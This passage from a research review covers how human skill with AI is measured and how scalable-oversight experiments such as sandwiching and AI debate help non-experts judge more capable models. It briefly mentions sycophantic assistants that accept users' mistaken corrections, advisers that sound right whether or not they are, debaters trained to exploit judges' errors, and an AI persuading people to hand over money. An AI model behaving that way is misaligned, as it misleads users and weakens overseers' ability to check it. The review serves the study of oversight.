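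Riedl and Weidmann estimated each person's solo ability from the answers the person gave alone, and collaborative ability from the answers the person gave with AI. They likewise estimated two difficulties for each question. They compared this model with a simpler one that had one ability per person. The two-ability model was clearly better at predicting answers that the researchers had held back from the calculation.

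Solo ability and ability with AI are related, but how closely is less certain. The correlation across all participants was 0.34, but three questions give only a rough estimate of someone's solo ability. Among participants who answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, which is the safer figure to use. Squared, it means that solo ability accounts for about 41% of the variance in ability with AI and leaves 59% unexplained. Even at the top of the uncertainty range, a correlation of 0.79, 38% is unexplained. People who do well alone will usually do well with AI, but their ranking changes. The variance in ability was also nearly 60% lower with AI, partly because the strongest participants had little room to improve on a multiple-choice test.

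### What people gained, and how

People working alone answered 55.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 71% for GPT-4o and 39% for Llama. After adjusting for question difficulty and participants' ability, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that people gained 24 percentage points from working with GPT-4o and 16 from working with Llama. The gain from Llama is surprising because Llama did worse alone than the people it was helping. The gain from GPT-4o is surprising because people working with it also beat GPT-4o alone, which the meta-analyses give little reason to expect. GPT-4o alone scored 32 points higher than Llama alone, but people working with GPT-4o scored only about 6 points higher than people working with Llama.

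Some of this came from people judging well whether to believe themselves or the AI. In half the design, participants gave a provisional answer before they opened the chat. In 1,395 cases, either the person's first answer or the AI's was right, but not both. Riedl and Weidmann added the rate at which people kept their own answer when it was right to the rate at which they switched to the AI's answer when that was right. For someone who sticks or switches without any idea who is right, the two rates add up to exactly 1, however often she switches. For these participants they added up to 1.47, so H exceeded F by 0.47 in the notation of the override condition.

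People who knew the subject better still did better with AI, but their advantage was slightly less than half as large as when they worked alone. Collaborative skill helped more on questions that the AI tended to get right. This suggests that a good part of the skill is getting a right answer out of an AI that can give one and then recognising it, and that catching the AI's mistakes is not the main part. People do fail at this. Riedl and Weidmann estimate that working with GPT-4o turned a right answer into a wrong one on 8.6% of questions, and about two thirds of those losses were on questions that GPT-4o alone usually got right.

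They also report that people improved on questions the AI could not solve alone, and take this as evidence that person and AI together produced answers neither already had. But they count a question as unsolvable for the AI if it was right in no more than half of its test runs, and those runs used a standard benchmark format, not a conversation. A participant who asked the AI to show its working, or rephrased the question, may have got a right answer that the AI could already give. This would still be a useful skill, but we would learn less from the result about what happens when the AI doesn't know the answer.

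### Working out what the AI knows

Theory of mind is the capacity to work out what someone else knows and intends. People with more of it do better in human teams, and Riedl and Weidmann examined whether this also holds for teams with an AI. They had a language model, GPT-4.1, rate each participant's messages from 0 to 5 for signs of theory of mind. Participants scored well if they told the AI how much physics they knew, supplied information it was missing, or asked whether it could be wrong. They scored badly if they typed "answer this question" without including the question.

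Participants rated higher on theory of mind did better with AI, though the ratings' link to accuracy alone was weaker and may not exist. The main scale also counted saying hello and thank you, which has little to do with knowing what information an AI has. But the result became stronger when Riedl and Weidmann used a narrower scale without these courtesies. The AI also tended to give better replies to questions on which a participant showed more theory of mind than they usually did.

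The evidence is suggestive at best. On the main scale, the estimated difference between the two links is 0.65, with a range from 0.02 to 1.26 that barely excludes zero. The same language model rated both the messages and the replies. A clear, complete message will also get a better reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knew, so, as Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge, their design cannot establish a cause. Users can still try asking themselves what the AI cannot know, since this takes almost no effort.

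### Advice that people cannot question

Riedl and Weidmann also reanalysed an older experiment, in which 1,621 people gave 65,840 answers. They judged whether reviews of books or beer were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the admission test for American law schools. Some worked alone. The others saw an AI's answer, its confidence and, in most conditions, an explanation, but could not reply to it. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

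On average, people with AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone in all three tasks. But the whole gain came from questions the AI got right. It got 23 questions wrong, and on every one of them people who saw its advice did worse than people who worked alone, by an average of 11 to 14 percentage points depending on the task. People with AI achieved between 21% and 38% of the improvement possible if they had taken the AI's answer whenever it was right and otherwise answered as people did alone.

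People also differed in how readily they deferred to the AI, and in two of the three tasks this varied almost as much as the quality of their judgement. This makes skill harder to measure, because a person who defers readily will look skilled with an accurate AI and unskilled with a poor one.

The two datasets don't establish that conversation protects people from an AI's mistakes. People gained on hard questions when they could talk to the AI and lost when they couldn't, but the tasks, AI systems and participants also differed. In addition, the AI's advice on those 23 questions in the older experiment was certainly wrong, whereas a chatbot may have given the right answer to some of the questions that Riedl and Weidmann count as unsolvable for it. A fairer test would use one AI and one set of questions, and allow only half the participants to ask the AI anything.

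Neither chatbot was far beyond the people using it. GPT-4o scored about 15 percentage points higher than they did and Llama about 16 lower, and both models are more than two years old. A leading model of late 2026 would probably answer nearly all of these questions correctly, leaving people almost no room to improve on it. The study makes a good case that working with AI draws on a separate ability when person and AI are fairly evenly matched, but it can't show whether the same ability matters when the AI is far ahead.

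### Experienced workers and AI agents

In *CollabSkill*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied longer and messier work with newer systems. They recruited 93 freelancers in the United States, who averaged 9.6 years' experience in their occupations, and gave them tasks from their own fields, such as preparing a spreadsheet itinerary for a four-day trip to Istanbul. For each session, they randomly paired the worker with one of five agents: Codex, Gemini CLI, Claude Code, Claude Cowork or Manus. The study produced 386 sessions on 165 tasks.

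Two AI judges marked each piece of work out of 100, using a marking scheme that an AI had written. Shao and colleagues compared the judges' marks for 135 pieces of work with marks based on schemes that people had written. The correlation was 0.72, or 0.66 including three outliers they had dropped, so the marks are usable but rough.

The method for separating the worker's contribution to a mark from the agent's comes from online gaming, where companies rate individual players from their teams' results. It treats each mark as the sum of the worker's skill, the agent's skill and random noise. Suppose the current ratings of a worker and an agent predict a joint score of 75, and they score 87. If both ratings are equally uncertain, both go up by the same amount. If the agent's rating already rests on 80 sessions and the worker is new, nearly all the credit goes to the worker. Because most workers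 use several agents and each agent works with many people, the ratings gradually become comparable.

Shao and colleagues also had agents do the same tasks alone, with instructions written by AI researchers. Workers in the top quarter by rated skill beat the agent working alone in 74% of comparisons, while those in the bottom quarter did so in 27%.

The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because the skill ratings come from the same sessions. If all the workers were equally skilled and each had an even chance of beating the agent in each of four sessions, the top quarter by number of wins would still have won 81% of the time and the bottom quarter 19%, purely by luck. Shao and colleagues ranked workers on adjusted marks rather than wins, so luck should matter less in their data, but it must account for some of the gap. Their method also doesn't allow for task difficulty, so a worker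 who happened to get easy tasks will look more skilled. A better check would be to rate the workers on some of their sessions and compare the top and bottom quarters on the rest.

On average, the workers seem to have added little. Their sessions averaged 78.6 points, while the three agents that Shao and colleagues ran alone averaged between 77 and 79. The agents' ranking also changed when people worked with them. Gemini CLI had the highest average of the three agents run alone but the lowest rating of the five used with people. Claude Cowork ranked above Claude Code, although both ran on the same model and differed mainly in their interface. A person's results with AI therefore depend on design choices that benchmarks of the model don't measure.

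### What the more successful workers did

Shao and colleagues had a language model search the records of all 386 sessions for the 11 observable behaviours in Anthropic's fluency index. Six of the behaviours were associated with significantly higher marks.

| What the worker did | Average mark with it | Average mark without it |
|---|---|---|
| Said who the work was for | 84.7 | 68.1 |
| Stated a preferred tone or style | 83.9 | 73.2 |
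| Gave examples of good work | 82.8 | 73.5 |
| Told the agent how to behave, such as to ask questions first | 82.6 | 74.9 |
| Explained the goal before asking for help | 79.8 | 69.6 |
| Specified the format | 79.6 | 71.1 |

All six are ways for workers to tell the agent what they want, which Dakan and Feller call description. The behaviours closest to discernment, such as checking facts and challenging weak reasoning, were not significantly related to the marks, and neither was the number of messages a worker sent.

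Checking may be more useful than this result suggests. People may check most when something has already gone wrong, which would make checking look ineffective, and the AI judges may have missed some of the errors that checking removed. Still, the result fits Riedl and Weidmann's finding that collaborative skill helps most where the AI is already capable. Description is also the part of the job that a user can still do when the agent knows far more than she does.

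Workers' attitudes to AI were mostly a poor guide to their rated skill. Familiarity with language models correlated modestly with it (0.30), as did comfort with delegating work to an agent (0.24). Trust in agents was about one point higher on a seven-point scale after the tasks among the less skilled half of workers, and hardly changed among the more skilled half. The survey can't show whether this brought anyone's trust closer to how reliable the agents were. Shao and colleagues advise against using their ratings to screen workers, which seems right given that each person had about four sessions.

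This study, too, provides little evidence about a wide gap in ability between people and AI, because most of these people had been doing their jobs for years and could judge a finished itinerary or contract for themselves.

### The AI floor

Anyone who tries to test this skill faces a further problem, which is that the AI may pass the test by itself. Peh and colleagues measure the problem with the AI floor, the chance of passing a test item by the best low-effort use of the AI, such as copying its answer. Let F be the chance that a candidate can do the part of the task that needs a person. If she can, she passes. If she can't, she falls back on the AI and passes with probability c, the floor. Her overall chance of passing is

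P = F + (1 − F)c = c + (1 − c)F.

Test designers have long used the same equation for guessing in multiple-choice tests. A guesser facing four options succeeds about a quarter of the time, but an AI floor can be anywhere from 0 to 1.

Suppose 50 of 100 candidates have the skill. With no floor, only those 50 pass. With a floor of 0.5, 25 of the others also pass by copying, so a third of the 75 who pass don't have the skill. In statistics, an item's information is how precisely its results pin down a person's ability. Peh and colleagues show that the share of information left after adding a floor is 1 − c/P, where c is the floor and P is the chance of passing with it. For a candidate whose ability matches the item's difficulty, F, the chance of passing without a floor, is 0.5. If c is also 0.5, then P is 0.75, and the share left is 1 − 0.5/0.75, or one third. It would take three such items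 to provide as much information as one item with no floor.

At an item's own difficulty, the share that survives is always (1 − c)/(1 + c), which falls quickly as the AI gets better.

| AI floor | Information that survives | Items needed to replace one with no floor |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82% | 1.2 |
| 0.25 | 60% | 1.7 |
| 0.50 | 33% | 3 |
| 0.71 | 17% | 5.9 |
| 0.90 | 5% | 19 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 199 |

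If participants in Riedl and Weidmann's data simply copied GPT-4o, the floor on a typical question would be 0.71. With an AI that was right 99% of the time, a test of that kind would need about 34 times as many questions to measure people as well as it does with GPT-4o. The loss is greater for weaker candidates. If someone has only a 20% chance of doing the human part and the floor is 0.5, she passes 60% of the time, and the item provides only a sixth of the information about her that it would with no floor. The equation is a simplification, since real candidates will often edit the AI's answer a little instead of either doing the work or copying.

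Test designers can at least estimate the floor before any candidate sees the item, by having the AI do the task repeatedly and marking the results. If the AI fails five runs out of five, the designer can be 95% confident only that the floor is below 0.45. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 0.10 takes 29 failures in a row.

### What was left for the person

In roughly 700 simulated runs in October 2026, Peh and colleagues found that a current commercial model could handle several familiar difficulties alone. It got a multi-step calculation right in all five runs and noticed conflicting figures in the materials in all ten. It corrected every error in a draft when it also had the source to compare, and it followed the rules in the materials. It stayed careful when the materials put it under pressure to do something careless.

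Delegation was just as hard to test. Peh and colleagues set up an agent to handle a stream of customer messages overnight, including demands for refunds and fake instructions to cancel orders. The agent made no refunds and no wrong cancellations, whether its instructions were careful or a single line long, so the test would not have exposed a candidate who wrote poor instructions.

Ten of the 16 main test items seemed safe against a candidate who pasted the task into an AI and sent back its reply. Peh and colleagues then considered candidates who would make slightly more effort, for example by pasting the task in pieces or passing each new message on to the AI. Only three of the ten items stayed safe in every condition, and three more were safe only against candidates who pasted once. Nine of the 16 items ended up depending on follow-up questions that candidates answer without the AI, and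 one item did not allow AI at all.

Peh and colleagues think the work that remains for the person is a mixture of acting and understanding. She has to notice information that arrives after the AI has done its work, know which decisions belong to somebody else, finish the work for the people who will receive it, and understand what she is sending them. Whether the AI leaves a decision to the right person can depend on small details of the materials. In one task, the model mostly handed a decision back to the person responsible for it. After Peh and colleagues removed two sentences that hinted the decision was that person's, the model made its own recommendation in seven or eight runs out of ten.

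These results call for caution because no real candidates took part, an AI assistant marked the runs, and every run used the same model. Peh and colleagues also work for the Straits Institute for Applied AI, which is developing the test as a commercial product. They keep the items secret, as testing organisations usually do, so outsiders cannot repeat the runs. But the equation for the floor does not depend on any of this. As models improve, a test will measure the person less and less if it marks only the finished work, without also testing her understanding with the AI switched off or requiring actions that only she can take.

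Tests of understanding also have a limit when the AI is far more capable than the person using it. A correct description of mistaken work counts as right, so the treasurer could pass by explaining exactly what her report says about heat loss in each flat, without having any idea whether the figures are correct. The test would still be useful for showing that she understood what she was recommending, but it would not show that she could tell a good estimate from a bad one.

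### Questionnaires and PISA 2029

Most existing measures of AI literacy avoid these difficulties by not having people work with AI. Peh and colleagues cite a review which found that only 3 of 16 AI literacy scales tested performance. The rest ask people to rate themselves, which measures confidence at least as much as skill, and people often misjudge how well they have done with AI. Other tests ask factual questions about how AI works, but someone may know that AI systems invent sources and still miss an invented source in her own report. Measurement is even less developed for AI agents. Another recent review that Peh and colleagues cite found no validated test of individuals that covers the full set of skills for controlling agents, such as setting their permissions and recovering from their errors.

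The largest attempt yet to measure AI literacy will come in 2029, when the OECD adds media and AI literacy to PISA, its international survey of what 15-year-olds know and can do. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) sets out a first draft of the assessment framework. ACER, the Australian research organisation that will run the survey, says the survey will cover more than 90 countries and economies. According to Media and Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students’ Media and AI Literacy*, students will work in simulated online environments that include social media and generative AI tools, which should reveal more than a questionnaire would.

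The designers will have to decide how those simulated tools behave. When PISA tested collaborative problem solving in 2015, students worked with scripted computer partners, so everyone who took a given task met the same behaviour. Peh and colleagues object that scripting an AI removes what a user has to handle, including the AI's mistakes. But a live AI would give each student a slightly different test, and if it was good enough, many students could pass by copying its answers.

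## Experiments in which the human judge knows less than the AI

The measurement studies provide little evidence about someone in the treasurer's position, who can't judge the heat-loss estimates herself. Experiments designed so that the judge knows less than the AI are closer to her case.

### Sandwiching

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Ajeya Cotra proposed a way for researchers to practise supervising AI systems more capable than any human before such systems existed. They would choose a task on which an AI is better than one group of people and worse than another, then look for ways to help the less capable group reach the judgements of the more capable one. She called this sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between theirs.

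*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with an example from medicine. People with no medical training try to get reliable advice from a language model that has absorbed a great deal of both medical research and nonsense. They do this without consulting a clinician or textbook, and clinicians assess the result only at the end. Until then, the non-experts are in the position everyone would be in with a far more capable system, because they have a knowledgeable adviser they can't fully trust and can't directly tell whether a decision is right.

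Cotra argues that if the same methods work for people at several levels of ability, in several subjects, there is no particular reason for them to fail once the AI overtakes the best human. That is a reasonable hope, but no sandwiching experiment can test it, because these experiments require experts who know more than the AI. One reader of Cotra's post objected that business owners and lawyers have faced the same problem for centuries. An owner who knows what she wants from a contract and a lawyer who knows the law still tend to write a worse contract together than an owner who is also a lawyer.

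Bowman and colleagues ran the first small test, using an answer key instead of the experts. One group answered specialised exam questions, and the other answered questions about 5,000-word stories but had only five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. Both groups could chat with an assistant that often made mistakes.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
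| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Four people alone, voting | 66% | 50% |
| AI alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with AI | 75% | 77% |
| Four people with AI, voting | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

Each vote was weighted by the voter's confidence. People with the AI clearly beat both people alone and the AI alone, which is surprising given the larger reviews of human-AI teams. But the results come from only eight people. Bowman and colleagues had dropped one person from each group because their high unaided scores would have closed the gap the study was about. Participants were also overconfident. When the four voters on the exam questions were jointly 99% confident, the highest the scale allowed, they were right 81% of the time.

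The participants' notes describe how they questioned the assistant. On the exam questions, they asked for separate facts and definitions before asking which answer was right, so that a wrong answer would not influence what followed. They also put each option to the assistant as a true-or-false question, restarted the conversation between questions, and looked for contradictions. With the stories, they asked for a quotation and then searched the text for it. They noticed that the assistant accepted their corrections too easily, even when they were the ones who had misunderstood, a form of sycophancy. These habits are sensible, but nobody compared people who used them with people who didn't. Some of the participants' other lessons, such as distrusting the assistant's arithmetic, are now out of date.

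### Debate and consultancy

In a chat, the person has to think of all the questions, whereas in a debate a second AI does much of that work. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, drawing on interactive proofs. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to refute, so that a judge who could not have found the flaw in an argument might still recognise it once an opponent pointed it out.

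Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked members of the public about American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. One statement was that the United States banned such flights, which held back an existing market. The other was that it paid for exploratory research and then lost interest, having concluded that supersonic airliners were not viable. The answer key counts the first as true. The debate went as follows:

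1. The judge said whether she believed that anyone had built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. She then chose between the two statements and rated her confidence from 0 to 100.
2. Two copies of the same AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, each wrote up to 100 words for one of the statements, without seeing what the other was writing. The first cited Concorde, which entered commercial service in 1976, and a 1973 ban on civil supersonic flight over the United States. The second argued that nobody can ban something that doesn't functionally exist.
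3. Each copy read the other's argument and replied, for three rounds in all.
4. The judge answered a question that showed whether she had been paying attention. She then chose a statement again and gave her new confidence.

An alert judge might have noticed that the first debater's own dates put the ban three years before Concorde carried a paying passenger. The second statement is not entirely false either, since the American government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress cut off the money in 1971. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists check them, so some of the judges they marked wrong may have been partly right.

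In the comparison condition, called consultancy, a single AI argues for a statement that is false in half the sessions, and the judge can question the AI. This setup is meant to imitate an adviser that has learned to sound right whether or not it is. It is a harsh baseline, because a judge would be right only half the time by always believing the AI, and most AI systems in ordinary use are right much more often than that.

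### Results up to 2024

The first experiments with human judges found no benefit from debate. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (April 2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues had people who knew a story write two arguments about a question on it, one for the right answer and one for a wrong answer. Reading both arguments did not make judges more accurate.

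In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (October 2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired professional writers to add counter-arguments, to test whether debate would help judges more if the debaters could reply to each other. Judges who read all the arguments were right 72% of the time and wrong 21%, and otherwise abstained. Judges who saw only the debaters' quotations from the story were right 75% of the time and wrong 17%, a difference that could be due to chance. Both groups could also look through the story for a few minutes, which may have left the arguments with little to add.

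Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, took the story away from the judge. Only the debaters could read it, and each round they could reveal short quotations that the judge knew to be genuine. The judges stated their odds before reading any argument and updated them after every round. Their final score was

score = log₂ p − 0.05t,

where p is the probability they gave to the right answer at the end and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who ends at 80% on the right answer loses 0.32 points, and one who ends at 90% loses 0.15, so it is worth up to three more rounds to get from one to the other. A judge who is 99% sure of the wrong answer loses 6.6 points. Under this rule, judges do best on average by stating the odds they really believe.

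Michael and colleagues found that judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, even though the debates were about a third shorter. The debaters were people, mostly students from New York University's debating team. When GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, argued instead, judges were equally accurate in both formats. The researchers suspected that GPT-4 was not yet good enough at either arguing or deceiving for the format to matter. They also found that in a third of the mistaken verdicts, the judge had stopped after one round or immediately after changing sides, so the debaters had no chance to answer her final reasoning.

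Khan and colleagues (2024) then used language models as debaters, again with a text that the judge couldn't see. Debate helped human judges substantially, and it became more useful as the debaters became more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and included some tasks with no hidden text. Carro and colleagues report in their review that debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly on those tasks.

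Much of the early benefit seems to have come from debaters finding evidence that the judge couldn't look up. That would help a treasurer who has forty pages and no time to read them. The early results are weaker evidence that debate would help her judge arguments she couldn't follow even with all the evidence in front of her, because anyone who read the whole story could have answered the questions without a debate.

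### Debates on unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues come closer to that case. They relied on what a capable AI knows and a layperson doesn't, rather than giving the debaters a secret text. Their 100 pairs of statements covered ten subjects, including nuclear fusion, quantum computers and mirror-image molecules. They ran five experiments and kept responses from 507 of the roughly 690 people they recruited. In each experiment, they aimed for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general subject, such as that supersonic aircraft don't exist. Participants weren't supposed to look anything up.

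The main comparison is between 92 people who read a debate and 80 who questioned a consultant. Readers can calculate from the published percentages how many people changed their minds.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right at the start | 38 of 92 (41.3%) | 41 of 80 (51.25%) |
| Right at the end | 53 of 92 (57.6%) | 39 of 80 (48.75%) |
| Began wrong, ended right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
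| Began right, ended wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

The consultant changed more minds than the debate did, but it moved people away from the truth about as readily as towards it, and it made them more confident. Debate corrected nearly five people for each one it misled. If the debate judges had just been guessing again, those who began right would have switched about as often as those who began wrong. A difference as large as the one between 35% and 11% would arise by chance only about once in a hundred times, so the debates probably moved people towards the truth.

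The size of the improvement is less impressive. The judges ended with 53 out of 92 right, and someone choosing between the two options by coin toss would do at least that well about 9% of the time. They started at only 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing, partly because so many began with a false belief. Those judges went from 20% to 44%, still below chance, while those who began with a true general belief went from 62% to 70%.

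In two further experiments, people read the same kind of debate and answered the question again before a discussion. Their accuracy rose by 11 points in one (52% to 63%) and 4 in the other (50% to 54%), and neither gain was statistically significant by itself. Across all three experiments, the accuracy of the 324 participants rose from 48% to 59%. A final figure that far above 50% is unlikely to be luck, but about 10 points is a better estimate of the gain than the 16 points in the headline result.

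The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker. The two groups began ten points apart and finished nine points apart, and chance alone would produce a final gap that large about one time in four. How the judges changed their minds is better evidence for debate than the difference in final accuracy.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether what people learned from a debate helped them answer related questions. After the debate about American policy, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Among 89 people, accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after it, on different questions. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit transfers, partly because the final score is so close to the 57.6% in the main experiment. But the experiment doesn't settle the question, because 58.4% was not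 significantly better than guessing, and the final scores in the two experiments could plausibly differ by as much as 15 points in one direction or 13 in the other.

A person who wanted only the right answers could have done much better by asking an AI directly. Carro and colleagues put the same questions to five commercial models that rank below Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks. Before reading any debate, each model answered between 84% and 93% of them correctly. Debate is meant for cases in which the user can't assume that the AI is trying to give the right answer, or can't tell whether it can. When an AI has a good record on similar questions, a person may well be less accurate if she judges a debate herself than if she accepts the AI's answer.

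These findings are about an AI that was only instructed to argue its side. An AI trained to win debates can also learn to exploit the judge's errors.

### Confidence, votes and discussion

Judges who were more confident after a debate tended to be right more often. In a pool of people from two of the experiments, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more. About a quarter of the judgements were made with confidence of 85 or more, and 75% of those were right. People who were less confident before the debate seemed to gain slightly more from it, though that difference may be due to chance.

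The highest accuracy came from combining several judges. After the experiment, Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate separately. The groups' majority votes were correct 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote in proportion to the judge's stated confidence raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. After the debate, the weighting made a difference to only two of the 72 groups, so it is too early to say that it helps.

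A gain of 19 points looks much larger than what individuals achieved, but most of the difference is arithmetic. If three people judge independently and each is right with probability p, their majority is right with probability

p²(3 − 2p).

At p = 0.45, a majority vote of three is right 42.5% of the time, and at p = 0.58 it is right 61.9% of the time. Voting makes a group less accurate than its members when they are usually wrong, and more accurate when they are usually right. The individuals in these groups improved by 13 points, so the accuracy of the vote rises by about 19. After the debate, a vote of three is about 4 points more accurate than one person's judgement, which is a useful gain for very little effort, provided that the judges don't all make the same mistakes.

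Discussing the debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate in a chat room for up to ten minutes, with a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. In another experiment, each person discussed the debate with two AI systems that took opposite sides. Accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change well within what chance could produce, and confidence again rose by 5 points.

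### What a user could practise

**Asking for the opposing case** is the best supported of the habits these experiments suggest. But the participants read a debate that someone else had arranged, and no experiment tested whether people who learn to request counter-arguments make better decisions with their own AI systems.

A single critique may help a weaker judge nearly as much as a full debate. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had one AI answer a programming or logic problem and a second AI agree or disagree with the answer, while a weaker AI judged. The critic's first statement provided nearly all the benefit, and further rounds added no measurable benefit. The critic helped in three of five pairings of models, where it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In the other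 two, the judge became much less likely to check anything after the critic had spoken, and treated the objection as testimony to summarise.

All the judges were AI systems, so it can only be inferred that people would behave the same way, but the advice takes little effort to follow. The treasurer could ask a second assistant what is wrong with the heat-loss estimates, and allow it to answer that nothing is. Any objection it raises would give her a specific point to check. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports some support from human judges, in an experiment where 369 people judged AI debates about detective stories. Slanted presentation shifted verdicts whichever side used it, but people who explained their verdict by physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

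If two assistants disagree, she could also ask them to find exactly where they differ. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI systems do this together, and the systems could change their positions. A weaker AI then judged correctly 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after an ordinary debate. Two assistants that disagree about whether heat pumps will pay for themselves, for example, may differ only on the price of electricity, which she can look into. The method assumes that both systems are honestly looking for the answer, an assumption that debate was designed to avoid.

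The case for **recording one's own view and confidence first** is mostly an inference. Every judge in Carro and colleagues' experiments did it, as did Michael and colleagues' judges, so neither study can show what difference it made. The best evidence is an older experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), cited by Bowman and colleagues, in which people and AI together did worse when the AI gave its answer and reasons before the person had attempted the problem. Committing early may also make people stubborn, as may have happened with the clinicians who kept a wrong first diagnosis. Of Carro and colleagues' 54 debate judges who began wrong, 35 were still wrong at the end. A written record at least lets a person see afterwards how often she was right when she felt sure, and she can keep count using Michael and colleagues' scoring rule. Their finding about judges who stopped too early also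 suggests hearing one more reply after changing one's mind, though they did not test that either.

**Pooling judgements with other people** has partial support. The votes came from people who had read real debates, but the groups existed only in the analysis, and no group had to act on its verdict. The comparison between voting and discussion is still useful to the cooperative. On Thursday the treasurer could hand round the best cases for and against the heat pumps, and have each member write down a verdict before anyone speaks. If the members vote before reading either case, and most start with the same mistaken belief about heat pumps, counting their votes will make the mistake look more certain.

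## Trials of training people and of changing how the AI behaves

None of the debate experiments tried to teach people to judge better. Some other researchers have taught people about AI and then observed how they used it. Others have changed the AI's advice, or how the screen presents it, without training the people. The experimenters usually planted or selected the AI's errors, so in most of these trials the AI was wrong far more often than a leading system would be on the same tasks.

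### Lessons that made people more suspicious

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian pupils in their last year of school. All the pupils read a general introduction to ChatGPT. About half, chosen at random, also spent a little over three minutes more reading about how it works, where it fails and how to use it sensibly. The pupils then worked through eight mathematics puzzles, each with a recommendation from ChatGPT that they could accept or reject. Four of the recommendations were wrong.

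| | General introduction only | With the AI-literacy text |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 80.9% | 63.2% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 44.1% | 51.3% |
| All decisions that were right | 62.5% | 57.2% |

Pupils who had read the longer text rejected more advice, both right and wrong, though the increase was statistically significant only for right answers. Suspicion should have been especially useful here because half the advice was wrong, yet these pupils made slightly fewer good decisions overall. They also felt better informed about how ChatGPT works and how to use it. A group of 36 is too small for precise estimates, but there is no sign in these figures that the text made anyone better at telling good advice from bad.

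Spotting a wrong answer did not help the pupils much either. They rejected 69 wrong recommendations and solved the puzzle in 22 of those cases, or 32%, when guessing among the four options would have given them 25%. Pupils who spent more time on the wrong recommendations accepted fewer of them, but pupils who spent more time on the right ones also rejected more of those.

Simply telling people to be sceptical works no better. In *Interacting with fallible AI*, Peters and Scharlau (2025) had people classify geometric shapes and judge whether images were real or AI-generated, with mock AI advice that got worse partway through. Telling some participants to question every piece of advice hardly changed how they used it, and they tended to perform slightly worse.

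Warnings may do more to reduce the errors people make after using an AI than the errors they make while using it. In one experiment in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, a simulated AI gave wrong advice about one kind of image. People working alone misclassified these images 4% of the time, while people with the AI did so 35% of the time, or 32% if they had been warned. In the second phase, the unwarned group misclassified 24% of such images and the warned group 15%.

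In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built and tested LLMimic, a game of about 15 minutes in which the player acts as a language model in training. The player first predicts the next piece of a text, then answers questions by imitating examples, and finally picks from pairs of replies the one a scoring system would reward. Some of the examples deal with persuasion and manipulation. Fan and colleagues randomly assigned 141 American adults to the game and 133 to a video about the history of AI. Everyone then chatted with an AI that tried to get them to donate to Save the Children, give money for no particular reason, or book a hotel that the system had marked as "featured".

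People who had played the game rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 out of 70, compared with 51.4 for those who had watched the video. Their odds of complying with the AI's requests were 42% lower, although the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 65%. The matching fall in probability is smaller. When the AI requested money for no reason, 32.4% of the video group agreed to pay, though no real money changed hands. Odds 42% lower would correspond to about 22% agreeing.

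The game made people harder to persuade whether the cause was good or bad, which Fan and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. They still see signs of discernment, because among the people who agreed to pay, players of the game gave more to the charity and less to the AI with no cause than the video group did. This is weak evidence, since it leaves out everyone who refused to pay. Players' self-rated literacy also did not explain why they resisted more, which is another reason to doubt that such questionnaires measure the skill that matters. Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* describes a study in which the more AI-literate users of ChatGPT overestimated their own performance more.

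One trial did produce more selective caution. Ayre, Taba and colleagues, in *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically about asking ChatGPT health questions?*, showed Australian adults without a university education either a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT for health advice. Both made people less willing to ask it about riskier health problems but had no effect on their willingness to ask about minor ones. The trial measured intentions rather than behaviour. It also addressed when to ask an AI, which may be easier to teach than how to judge its answers, because people can often tell that a question is serious without knowing the answer.

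### Practising the conversation

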